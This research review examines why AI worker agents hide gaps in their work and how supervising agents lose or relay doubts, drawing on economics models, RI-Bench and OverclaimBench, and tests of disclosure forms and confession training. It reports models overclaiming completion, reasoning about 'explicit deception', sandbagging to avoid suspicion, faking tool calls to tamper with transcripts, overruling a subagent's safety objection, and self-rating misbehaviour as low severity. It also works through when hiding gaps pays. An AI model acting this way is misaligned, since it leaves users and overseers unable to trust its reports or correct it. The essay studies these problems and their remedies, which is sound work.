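In one experiment, a user stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and each model had to say whether the user was correct. The models first answered alone, then reconsidered over several rounds, seeing the others' latest answers each time. Their accuracy fell as the discussion went on. When the researchers gave each model a ranking of how readily its peers agreed with mistaken users, the accuracy of the final majority was 10.5 percentage points higher.

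One measure used by Kasprova and colleagues, "stance-change sycophancy", is how often a model endorses the user's wrong answer after privately choosing a different one. This is close to knowing something and not saying it, but the private choice might have been only a weak guess. The models also couldn't express doubt, because they could answer only "correct" or "incorrect". The experiment therefore measured agreement with a user rather than silence towards a supervising agent.

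Agents can also defer to each other. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) scores this separately, from 0 for an agent that reasons independently to 100 for one that only echoes the other agents. Xie and colleagues cite experiments by Qu and colleagues (2026) in which simulated peers misled a model that started with the right answer far more easily than they corrected one that started with a wrong answer. If the same holds in teams, a worker agent could abandon a justified doubt after hearing that everyone else is satisfied.

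A worker who has no wish to flatter anyone might still gain by deferring to a manager. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), an economics paper, considers a firm that wants a worker to investigate something but has no objective measure of whether the answer is right. The manager can only compare the worker's answer with what the manager has found, and pay more when the two agree. This encourages the worker to investigate, because careful work tends to bring the two answers closer together. But a worker who has some idea of the manager's view can also earn more by shifting the answer towards it.

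A model could learn the same habit from a grader that rewards reports for matching its own impression of the work. Suppose a supervising agent writes, "The rounding fix looks right to me, please confirm." If the worker's training rewarded agreement, it may confirm the fix without mentioning the test it skipped.

Deference to a stated opinion can't be the main cause of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench, though, because its prompts contained no opinion for the agents to echo. Greenblatt's experience also suggests that agents defer less to other agents than to people. When an AI reviewer told a worker that part of a task was missing, the worker often made excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist. It responded much more readily to even a hint from a human user. Agents may therefore flatter a supervising agent less than they would a human, but also cooperate with it less.

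### When admitting costs more than hiding

The relationship between a worker and its reviewer can make silence worthwhile even if nobody has expressed an opinion. Suppose that admitting a gap costs the worker c, and that hiding it costs d if the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability q. Hiding then has an expected cost of q × d, so admitting pays when

c < q × d

If an agent loses 0.3 for admitting a gap (c = 0.3) and 1 when a hidden gap is caught (d = 1), admitting is the better choice only when the reviewer catches more than 30% of hidden gaps. The average loss from hiding is 0.2 at a 20% detection rate and 0.5 at a 50% rate, compared with 0.3 for admitting.

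If a worker fares no worse when caught hiding a gap than when admitting it, staying silent is never worse on average, however good the reviewer is. A supervising agent could easily create this situation by accident if it sends work back whether the worker admits a gap or the supervisor discovers it. Then c and d are equal, and a worker that hides its gaps has some chance of avoiding the extra work and is no worse off if caught. To make admitting worthwhile, the supervising agent would have to treat a concealed gap more harshly than an admitted one.

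The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In Advani's customer-service tests, false claims of success were rare in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result, which fits the explanation. But an agent that weighed its chances of being caught should also claim full coverage less often when it has read less, because the claim is easier to disprove. In OverclaimBench, how much the agents had read made little difference to how often they claimed full coverage. This suggests that they weren't estimating the chance of being caught for each report, although admitting a larger gap might also have brought a larger penalty.

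### Paying for bad news

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the standard economic remedy for hidden effort with an employer who can't see how hard a gold miner works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. Finding gold is worth $2,000 to the employer, and the other outcome is worth $500. A $100 bonus for finding gold persuades the miner to work hard and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

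This bonus gives the miner a reason to work hard but not to report bad news. Suppose the miner learns halfway through that the chance of finding gold is only 10%, and that the employer would close the mine if told. By staying silent, the miner keeps an expected bonus of $10 (10% of $100). Ignoring the effort the miner would save by stopping early, the employer would have to pay at least $10 for the warning.

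Levitt and Snyder show in *Is No News Bad News?* (1997) that an employer who wants early warnings may have to reward workers for bringing bad news. But this can weaken the incentive to work hard, because a lazy worker is more likely to have bad news. Cancelling a project also destroys evidence about the worker's effort, since nobody finds out how the project would have ended. The employer may therefore do better by committing in advance to continue some unpromising projects.

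Similarly, a supervising agent that accepts every admission without question could encourage workers to give up early and report the rest as a gap, which would be honest but would leave the work unfinished.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a related problem in training models to judge whether programs contained bugs. A large enough reward for honest verdicts on buggy programs also pushed the models towards calling correct programs buggy. For code, the researchers estimated that this would begin once the expected reward for an honest verdict was about 2.15 to 2.2 times the reward for bluffing. Almost no ratio raised honesty from the start of training without this side effect. At a ratio of 2, two models' rates of recognising correct programs changed little over 100 training steps (from 80% to 79% and from 74% to 78%), though one of them fell to 65% along the way. For a supervising agent,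 the equivalent danger would be a worker that reports gaps it doesn't have.

### When silence counts as bad news

A supervising agent might not need to reward subordinates for reporting bad news if it can draw the right conclusion from their silence. The economists Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this idea in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can withhold this information but can't lie about it.

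The argument also applies to file reviews. Suppose each worker has read some share of its files, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, and can either report the true figure or say nothing. If the supervising agent assumes that silent workers have read the average of 50%, every worker that has read more than 50% will say so. The workers that stay silent will then have read only 25% on average. Once the supervising agent realises this, every worker above 25% will report its figure, and the average for the silent workers will fall again. This continues until the supervising agent takes silence to mean that a worker has read practically nothing, and every worker that has read more says so.

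The argument requires every worker to know how much it has read. Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails when some people may have no information to disclose. He was writing about company managers. When a manager stays silent, investors can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can keep quiet without giving it away.

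Suppose that half of the workers in the file-review example never noticed how much they had read. They stay silent whatever the figure is, and have read 50% on average. The other workers stay silent only if they have read less than some threshold, t. The threshold settles where a worker gains nothing by speaking up, which is where t equals the average for all silent workers:

t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t)

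The numerator adds the contributions of workers that don't know their figure and workers that know it is below t. The denominator is the share of workers that stay silent. The solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 41%. A worker that knows it has read only 20% of its files can therefore stay silent, and the supervising agent will reasonably estimate that it has read about 41%.

If 90% of workers know their figure, the threshold falls to about 24%. Making workers better at noticing gaps could therefore help, both because they would have more to report and because silence would look more suspicious.

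The example also assumes that workers can't lie, but more than half of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench ended in an overclaim. A worker that can falsely claim to have read everything doesn't need to keep quiet to hide a gap. The example depends on the supervising agent being suspicious too, whereas Greenblatt found AI reviewers "surprisingly gullible".

### How worker agents differ from employees

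These economic models describe people who choose what to say after considering how it will affect their pay. A trained model can behave as though it did this without making that calculation. If false claims of completion earned more reward in training than admissions of a gap, training would have made the false claims more common, much as an employee might learn from experience which reports please the boss. The comparison seems reasonable to this extent, and the o3 experiment supports it, since the late version's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

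But a worker agent isn't paid and usually has no career with its supervising agent. Getting caught hiding a gap has no lasting effect on the model unless a developer later trains it on the episode. The values of c, d and q that matter most may therefore be those from past training, when the reviewer was a grader. Stricter checking by a supervising agent would catch more gaps but might not make the same worker more candid on its next assignment. Telling the worker about the checks might change what it reports, depending on the model.

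Rewards also affect models and employees differently. Employees can start reporting bad news as soon as their employer announces a bonus for it, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces during training. If the model never admits a gap in training, even a large reward for admitting one will have no effect.

A supervising agent has an advantage over a human employer because software can keep a worker agent's full transcript and search it easily, while an employer has no complete record of an employee's working day. This should make q easier to raise for agents than for people, at least for gaps that leave a trace in the transcript.

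The disclosure-cost model also doesn't require agents to develop goals of their own, such as avoiding replacement, which Rauba and colleagues emphasise.

### What would show deliberate concealment

A false report isn't enough to show that an agent deliberately concealed a gap, because the other explanations can all produce the same report. Researchers would also need evidence that the model had registered the gap when it wrote the report and omitted it to keep the recipient from finding out.

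It can be hard to show that an agent knew the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that refused to refund a customer's card, citing a store-credit rule it had made up. The invented rule saved the shop money, which suggests a deliberate lie but doesn't prove one, because language models also make up rules that benefit nobody. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the agent knew the customer was entitled to the refund.

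The model's written reasoning sometimes provides such evidence. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late version of o3 reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It called its plan to break the promise "explicit deception", carried it out and didn't tell the user. That silence is hard to explain as an innocent oversight.

However, a model may reason this way without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

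Actions whose only purpose is to mislead a checker are stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Another example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation found that agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts had tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. So a supervising agent can trust a transcript only if the worker can't edit it.

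These cases show that some models can take deliberate steps to mislead a checker, but not that ordinary unreported gaps have the same cause. Greenblatt doubts that they do. He attributes most of what he has seen to habits learned in training, combined with something like self-deception.

It can be hard to judge whether an agent's false report is a lie. Greenblatt, for example, set up software that wouldn't let an agent stop until it wrote a sentence saying that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. Greenblatt calls this a lie, but agents also had to write the sentence to end the run, and they may have learned to use it just for that.

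A more direct experiment would use worker agents that have already recorded a gap in their notes, such as a skipped test. The researchers would tell half of them that the supervising agent will search their transcripts, and the other half that it will read only their final message. If the first group admitted the gap much more often, failure to notice the gap couldn't explain the difference, and deliberate concealment would be a serious possibility, especially if workers in the second group also deleted the note.

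## Does a supervising agent keep the doubts it is given?

When a worker agent reports a skipped test, the warning helps only if the supervising agent acts on it or passes it on. Researchers can study this step without knowing why other workers stay silent, by writing the worker's output themselves and observing what the supervising agent does with it.

Xie and colleagues took this approach in RI-Bench, which tests how agents in senior roles handle material passed up to them. They ran eight models through 12,392 episodes drawn from cases in public records. In each episode, the model played the chair of a UK parliamentary committee reporting on witnesses' evidence, a chair at a machine-learning conference deciding whether to accept a paper, or a judge ruling on lawyers' arguments in a US Supreme Court case. These institutions' rules require the senior person to relay evidence, weigh arguments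 or check assertions, so the researchers could test each duty separately.

The final answer alone often doesn't show whether an agent did its duty. A chair that weighs reviewers' arguments and one that counts their votes may accept the same paper. The researchers therefore planted or altered material in each case so that the careful and easy approaches would produce different results.

Each model worked under two prompts. The plain prompt gave the role and the task, and the duties prompt added a list of five to seven duties. The agents opened the files themselves, and in the median episode they opened every one. So when an agent left out a caveat, it had usually opened the document that contained it.

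### Limitations that witnesses stated

The parliamentary task most closely resembles a supervising agent summarising its workers' reports. For each of 120 inquiries, Xie and colleagues chose one factual claim from each of two witnesses on opposite sides. They had a model rewrite each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample, a restricted area, a short period or provisional results. The committee chair then read all the evidence and wrote a report.

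In an invented example, a witness writes, "In our survey of 40 rural clinics, 60% had too few nurses," and the chair's report says, "60% of clinics have too few nurses." A reader can't tell that the figure comes from only 40 clinics, all of them rural.

The researchers counted a loss only if a report cited the claim and left out both of its limitations. A report that mentioned rural clinics but left out the sample size would not have counted. Even so, under the plain prompt the chairs dropped both limitations from 410 of the 877 claims they cited (47%).

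| Model | Both limitations lost, plain prompt | Both limitations lost, duties prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% | 42% |
| All eight | 47% | 33% |

The duties prompt told the chair, among other things, to "distinguish contested evidence and uncertainty from established findings". It didn't tell the chair to repeat the limitations attached to each claim, and a more direct instruction might have worked better. The duties prompt made no difference to Opus 5, which already had the lowest rate, or to Qwen3.5, which had one of the highest.

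Chairs also cited more claims under the duties prompt, so part of the improvement could have come from citing different claims. But among the 723 claims that chairs cited under both prompts, the loss rate fell from 46% to 33%, much as it did overall. Under the duties prompt, chairs restored at least one limitation to 139 of these claims, but dropped both limitations from another 51 that had kept at least one under the plain prompt.

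A limitation can also disappear because the chair leaves out the whole claim, which a count of only cited claims misses. Under the plain prompt, the chairs left out more than half of the 1,920 planted claims. Only 467 (24%) reached the report with at least one limitation, and the duties prompt raised this to 705 (37%).

Leaving out a claim along with its limitations doesn't mislead anyone about that claim, so it makes sense for the main measure to exclude these cases. But a supervising agent could do more harm this way. For example, it could leave out a worker's warning about a skipped test and tell its user that the change is ready.

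The chairs don't seem to have removed limitations selectively to strengthen one side. In each inquiry, one witness agreed with the recorded outcome and the other disagreed. Under the plain prompt, chairs were somewhat more likely to cite the witness who agreed (50% against 41%). But they dropped limitations from the two witnesses' claims at similar rates (49% and 44%), and the difference could be chance. This is only a rough check, because the recorded outcome wasn't necessarily the conclusion the chair favoured. Ordinary shortening may be a better explanation, because a sentence still reads well without its qualifications.

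### What counts as keeping a limitation

The loss rates depend heavily on who decides whether a limitation has survived. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made most of these decisions and had to support each one with an exact quotation from the report. Three people then labelled a sample of 200 claims. Among the cited claims in the sample, their majority verdict gave a loss rate of 47%, the same as the model's, but their individual rates ranged from 14% to 85%.

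Much of this disagreement was about which wording counts as a warning about the evidence. If a report said that "one survey found" a shortage of nurses, for example, a lenient reader might count that as a warning and a strict reader might not.

The human labels also make the duties prompt look less effective. The prompt reduced the loss rate by 14 percentage points according to the model's labels. Xie and colleagues re-estimated the reduction from the human labels and got 8 points for the majority verdict and 8, 4 and 0 points for the three individual annotators. The annotator whose labels showed no reduction had departed from the written guidelines.

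The researchers therefore use the rates to compare models and prompts, not as absolute measurements. They have since tried replacing the labels with simpler factual questions, such as whether the report kept each limitation. Two new annotators agreed on 9 of 12 claims, and the model's labels matched the final human decision on all 12. This is encouraging, but 12 claims are far too few to show that the new method is reliable.

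### One detailed objection against three vague approvals

A supervising agent often hears from several workers at once. If three say in general terms that a program is ready for release, but the fourth names a test that nobody ran, the supervising agent should still look into the missing test.

The peer-review task creates a similar conflict with 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote four new reviews of each paper. Three argued against the conference's actual decision in generic terms, and the fourth supported it with specific points from the paper. An area-chair agent read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, and recommended a decision. A program-chair agent read the same documents and the recommendation, then made the decision.

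Under the plain prompt, the decision followed the generic majority in 48% of cases. The duties prompt, which told the chairs to weigh evidence instead of counting votes, lowered this to 28%.

A chair that agrees with the majority may have reached the same conclusion from the paper rather than by deferring. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues also gave each model the paper without reviews. Under the plain prompt, the models then disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time. Chairs that ignored the reviews would therefore have sided with the generic majority about that often. The other 17 percentage points are a better estimate of the reviews' influence than the full 48%.

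| Model (plain prompt) | Followed the generic majority | Reached the same decision from the paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% |

The generic majority had no overall effect on Opus 5, but it nearly tripled the rate at which GLM-5.3 went against the conference's decision. Under the duties prompt, the eight models together reached the majority's decision 28% of the time, slightly less often than when they had only the paper (34%).

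Most of the reviewers' influence on the chairs came from their arguments, and the chairs weren't simply averaging scores. When the researchers removed every numerical score, the share of decisions that followed the majority fell by only 3 percentage points.

Specific reviews did sway chairs when the two sides were equal in number. With two specific reviews against the conference's decision and two generic ones for it, chairs sided with the specific reviews 51% of the time, compared with the 31% who reached the same verdict from the paper alone. But chairs also followed a generic majority more often as it grew. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, they followed it 28% of the time when it was two against one, 53% at three against one and 62% at four against one. A supervisor may therefore give a worker's specific warning less weight as more workers send vague approvals, much as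 groups in hidden-profile studies often fail to act on a fact that only one member holds.

The program chair rarely changed the outcome. It agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions under the plain prompt. The duties prompt included an instruction to override recommendations that merely counted votes, but the program chair still agreed in 891 of 939. Some agreement is natural between two agents that read the same documents, but a second supervising agent that starts from the first one's conclusion may do little to restore a doubt that the first one dismissed.

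### When the majority is right

The duties prompt also made chairs more likely to go against majorities that had good arguments. In a control version, three specific reviews supported the conference's decision and one generic review opposed it. Chairs followed the majority in 99% of these cases under the plain prompt and in 91% under the duties prompt. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate fell from 97% to 83%. A supervising agent with similar instructions might give more attention to a lone doubt, whether or not the doubt deserves it.

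We also can't assume that the lone reviewer was right in the main test, so the 48% is not an error rate. The conference's decision is only a reference point, and good reviewers often disagree about papers. In a pilot check of four papers, two machine-learning specialists found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often than a generic reviewer's, but they mostly judged the majority's side better grounded overall.

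A separate test on 119 other submissions kept the real reviewers' three-to-one split in scores and changed only which side had the specific reviews. Under the plain prompt, 691 of 711 decisions stayed the same. The chairs may have been counting votes, but the real majority usually agreed with the conference's decision, so the chairs may instead have been following the evidence in the paper.

### A false fact that the record contradicts

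A supervising agent can check a worker's claim if it has the underlying record. In the court task, Xie and colleagues placed one false procedural fact in one side's arguments, most often about what the lower court had decided. The judge also had the correct record. Across 120 cases, the judges repeated the false fact as true in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 81 of those rulings.

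This is reassuring, but the task made checking unusually easy. Every judge was instructed to begin with the history of the case, including the lower court's decision. About 90% of the planted errors concerned that decision or how the case had reached the Supreme Court, which the judge had to establish anyway. A supervising agent might have no such reason to look up a worker's claim. The models may also have remembered some of these well-known cases from their training, so they could have avoided the error without consulting the record.

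The judges usually gave the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had misstated it. Under the plain prompt, they openly corrected the error in 9% of rulings. The duties prompt raised this to 25%, but the judges adopted the error just as often. Claude Opus 5 openly corrected the error in 53% of its rulings under the plain prompt and 84% under the duties prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5 almost never did so under either prompt.

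If a supervising agent corrects a worker's false statement without saying so, its ruling is accurate, but its user has no reason to doubt the rest of that worker's report.

The human annotators disagreed here too. The estimated adoption rate ranged from 0% to 13% across their individual labels and was 1% by majority verdict. The majority verdict also confirmed that the duties prompt increased open corrections, by about 15 percentage points.

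### From prepared documents to live workers

The agents in RI-Bench couldn't question a witness, a reviewer or a lawyer. The area chair wrote a recommendation for the program chair, but the two couldn't discuss it. A supervising agent with live workers could ask them what a caveat means or send the work back. Conversation might help the supervising agent understand a doubt, or it might let the workers persuade it to drop one.

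Xie and colleagues also didn't run a control in which the same models handled the same documents without a senior role. So we can't tell whether the senior role made the agents less careful, or whether they would have dropped as many limitations from any long set of documents.

A known gap in an agent's work, such as "I didn't open 22 files", is work that nobody has done, unlike the limitations here, such as sample size, which qualify a witness's evidence. A gap may be harder to overlook because it suggests an obvious next step. But a supervising agent may also have more reason to leave it out, since mentioning it means admitting that the job isn't finished.

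The legal reviews by Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervising agents also lose information from live workers. A live objection doesn't always change the outcome, either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that a supervising agent overruled a subagent's safety objection.

The software that runs the supervising agent can also affect whether it keeps the doubts it is given. Xie and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the duties prompt in two agent programs, on 20 parliamentary inquiries that had been difficult for other models. In the program from the main test, the model dropped both limitations from 19 of the 26 claims it cited. In DeepSeek's own program, it dropped them from 10 of 32. The numbers are small, and the choice of program made little difference under the plain prompt, but a developer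 can't safely assume that a model's loss rate in one program will hold in another.

Choosing a more capable model may not solve the problem either. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both a general capability index and the average of the three RI-Bench tasks under the plain prompt, but GLM-5.3 ranked third on the index and last on RI-Bench. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since the index used each model's best setting and the researchers ran them all at medium effort.

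### Claims passed on unchecked

A supervising agent can also mislead its user by faithfully repeating a worker's overclaim. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement of this problem in Claude Opus 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the acknowledgement came from a review in which Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions.

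Mythos 5 objected that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future analysis. The review shows that the company had seen signs of the problem, but it doesn't give a rate, so we can't tell how often Opus 5 does this.

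The same card reports that Opus 5 is substantially better than earlier models at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. That measure covers the model's own use of tools earlier in the transcript, so a model could do well on it and still repeat a subagent's false claim.

Opus 5's good results in the court task don't contradict this, because the judge had the correct record in the same folder as the lawyers' arguments. A supervising agent that receives only a summary has no such record to check.

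In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same month, describes broader alignment testing that includes longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Fewer false claims of completion should make these models more reliable as workers. But a supervising agent also has to check claims about work it didn't do, and the overall rate of false claims doesn't measure how often it does.

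## Do disclosure rules and honesty training work?

A supervising agent can keep only the doubts its workers report. The simplest way to get more of them is mandatory disclosure, in which a prompt, rule or report field requires an agent to state what it left undone. Developers can also train models to be more candid. Nearly all tests of these remedies used reports to users, monitors or scoring software, so they are indirect evidence of what a worker would tell a supervising agent.

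### Asking for an honest account

Asking agents how they scoped their work isn't enough to prevent misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues asked this of every agent in OverclaimBench, and 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. But they had no comparison group without the request, so we can't tell whether asking helped, hurt or made no difference.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a disclosure rule. The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a test program that had crashed, and showed six models the user's request and the failed result. The baseline prompt asked for an accurate and helpful answer. Another prompt also told the model to disclose the limitation and not to claim any access, check or completion that it couldn't support. Human annotators judged the responses,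 all of which were addressed to users rather than to supervising agents.

Under the baseline prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. The honesty instruction lowered this to 9.3%, but its effect varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34% to 3%, while Nemotron Super 3's fell only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

Most of the false claims came from tasks in which the user pushed for them. In a fifth of the tasks, the user insisted on a choice between answers. The first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested falsely claimed success in 85% of their baseline responses to these tasks, which accounts for 17 percentage points of their overall rate of 28.5%. When the user applied no pressure, their rate was close to zero. The experiment therefore mostly shows that an honesty instruction can counteract a request that discourages honesty. A supervising agent that asks "Did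 the tests pass, yes or no?" might be making such a request.

OverclaimBench didn't pressure its agents in this way, but nothing alerted them to their gaps either, and that seems to matter. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a model had to look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable result. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

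Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses under the main prompt when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but showed "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of the responses were dishonest. An agent that leaves a file unopened gets even less warning, because it sees no result at all.

Developers can sometimes reduce overclaiming by wording tool results more clearly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wordings of tool results. With the misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of their answers, depending on the type of claim. Clear wording reduced this to 8% for claims about scope, 0% for completeness and 20% for uncertainty. It hardly helped with identifiers, which agents still got wrong 94% of the time, for example by presenting a document's number as the number of a scan. Some apparent dishonesty among subordinate agents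 may therefore come from tool output that doesn't indicate when results are partial.

### Required fields

A required field does more than a request because software can detect an empty one. In the payments example used earlier, a worker fixed a rounding error and ran 212 tests, one of which the testing software skipped. It might complete a form like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Worker's entry |
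|---|---|
| Status | Fix written, testing incomplete |
| Evidence | 211 tests passed, run after the last edit |
| Work not done | Did not read the three programs that call the rounding function |
| Checks not run | One test skipped because no database was available. It checks how the database stores rounded amounts |
| Confidence | High for the calculation, low for stored amounts |
| Next action | Run the skipped test with a database connected |

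Zhu and colleagues tested a similar form with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The form reduced false claims of success to 0.8%, and none of the six models exceeded 2%. Sethi and colleagues tested a single required line before the answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED".

| Test | No special instruction | General instruction | Required field |
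|---|---|---|---|
| False success (Zhu and colleagues) | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Dishonest responses (Sethi and colleagues) | 14.1% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The general instruction in the second row told the model to check whether the tool had returned what it needed, but didn't name failure as a possible answer. Sethi and colleagues think this explains the difference, because a model told only to answer needs an approved alternative. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks (software for building agents) and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails.

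Responses that left out the line contained fabricated values 46% to 49% of the time, so software could treat a missing line as a warning. Including the line in the prompt didn't eliminate dishonest responses everywhere. When the researchers added it to the standard prompt of CrewAI, one of the frameworks, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

Every task in both tests contained a failure, so a model that always reported failure would have done well. The tests therefore don't show whether a required field also makes workers report gaps that don't exist. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, constraints and format of the prompt together, so the fields may not account for all of the improvement. An accurate field also doesn't guarantee an accurate report, because Sethi and colleagues saw responses with a correct "FAILED" line followed by a false explanation.

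Agents may also leave out whatever a form doesn't cover. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles such as a read-only source folder. When agents could end an attempt by sending a ticket to a human, the share of runs that used all 80 allowed steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

The tickets almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and testing. The researchers list six subjects for the ticket: the obstacle, the evidence, attempts to recover, why the agent needs help, what help it needs and when work can resume. None of these directly covers how much of the repair the agent had finished or tested, which may explain the omissions, but the researchers didn't compare different ticket forms.

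*Handoff Debt* (2026) is closer to communication between agents, because it examines how one coding agent takes over another's interrupted task. Notes with fixed fields helped the second agent when the important evidence fitted the fields, but could hurt when it didn't. In one repair task, an agent that received the first agent's raw record succeeded, while agents that received summaries or structured notes failed. Structured notes should probably include space for free text, though we can't tell from one task how often this matters.

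None of these experiments compared the gaps workers reported to a supervising agent with and without a disclosure form, and no such controlled test seems to exist yet. The experiments also didn't test a confidence field like the one in the example.

### Could a required statement create false assurances?

A required field might turn some omissions into overclaims. An agent that would otherwise have said nothing about coverage has to put something under "files not read", and "none" is an easy answer. The published experiments don't test this hypothesis directly. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related conceptual argument that when software requires one answer from an uncertain agent, later agents can treat that answer as settled.

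In OverclaimBench, agents overclaimed in 409 reports, admitted the gap in 152 and omitted it in 213. If a required field forced the 213 silent agents to make a statement, and they lied as often as the agents that had already made one, 155 of the omissions would become overclaims and 58 would become admissions. Misleading reports, counting both overclaims and omissions, would fall from 622 to 564, but outright false ones would rise from 409 to 564.

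Whether that would be an improvement depends on the supervising agent. If it ignores missing information, it gains 58 warnings and loses little. If it normally investigates when a report doesn't mention coverage, the 155 new false statements could stop it from doing so.

In the tests by Zhu and Sethi and their colleagues, forced statements made reports more honest, which counts against the hypothesis. But in both tests the model had access to the evidence of failure. A required field could plausibly still produce false assurances when an agent has lost track of what it read, even if it produces admissions when a tool has visibly failed.

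Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, found another way a completed form can mislead. They gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The misbehaviour was following a planted hint to an answer or tailoring advice to a personal characteristic, rather than leaving work unfinished. Each report had six required fields, including a severity rating. GPT-5 separately judged which cases the models should have reported.

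When reporting was optional, models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. Requiring them to use the reporting tools at least once raised this to 87, and telling them that their evaluation depended on it raised it to 147. Models also reported cases that didn't warrant it, so these figures don't show what share of the warranted cases they disclosed. The extra reports were almost all rated low in severity.

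Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. They seem to mean misbehaviour that the models themselves rated high-severity, because in one of their examples DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a case that the judge considered severe, but called it "low-severity". A supervising agent that sorted reports by the models' own ratings would have put that one near the bottom.

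The models also preferred an AI monitor to a human one. When the researchers offered junior, senior and lead human monitors, the models almost never chose the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for lenient monitors. It could also reflect a belief that minor matters should go to junior staff. Letting workers choose their reviewer would still be risky.

Requiring reports to include fields for specific details might limit the damage from false assurances. In the AgentSWE reports described earlier, Wang and colleagues found six in which builders of new agents made claims that the records contradicted. In four of the six, the builders vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A builder could truthfully write "tests passed" about an earlier version, but if the report had a field for the version tested, the builder would have to lie to hide that the final version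 was untested. Nobody has shown that such a field would make answers more honest, though it would make false ones easier to disprove.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Training can discourage admissions when one score covers both the work and the report. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method that scores the two separately. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate confession, which training rewards only for honesty.

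Suppose a worker skips a test and claims in its answer that every test passed. The reward could then work as follows, with invented scores:

1. A grader reads the answer, misses the false claim and awards 1 point.
2. The worker then writes a confession about how it did the task.
3. A grader awards the confession 1 point if it admits the skipped test and 0 if it denies skipping anything.
4. The answer keeps its point in either case.

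The worker earns 2 points for confessing and 1 for denying. If a single score had covered everything, admitting the skipped test might have lowered that score from 1 to 0.6, and training would have favoured the false claim. In the disclosure-cost model, rewarding the confession separately removes the penalty for admitting the gap there.

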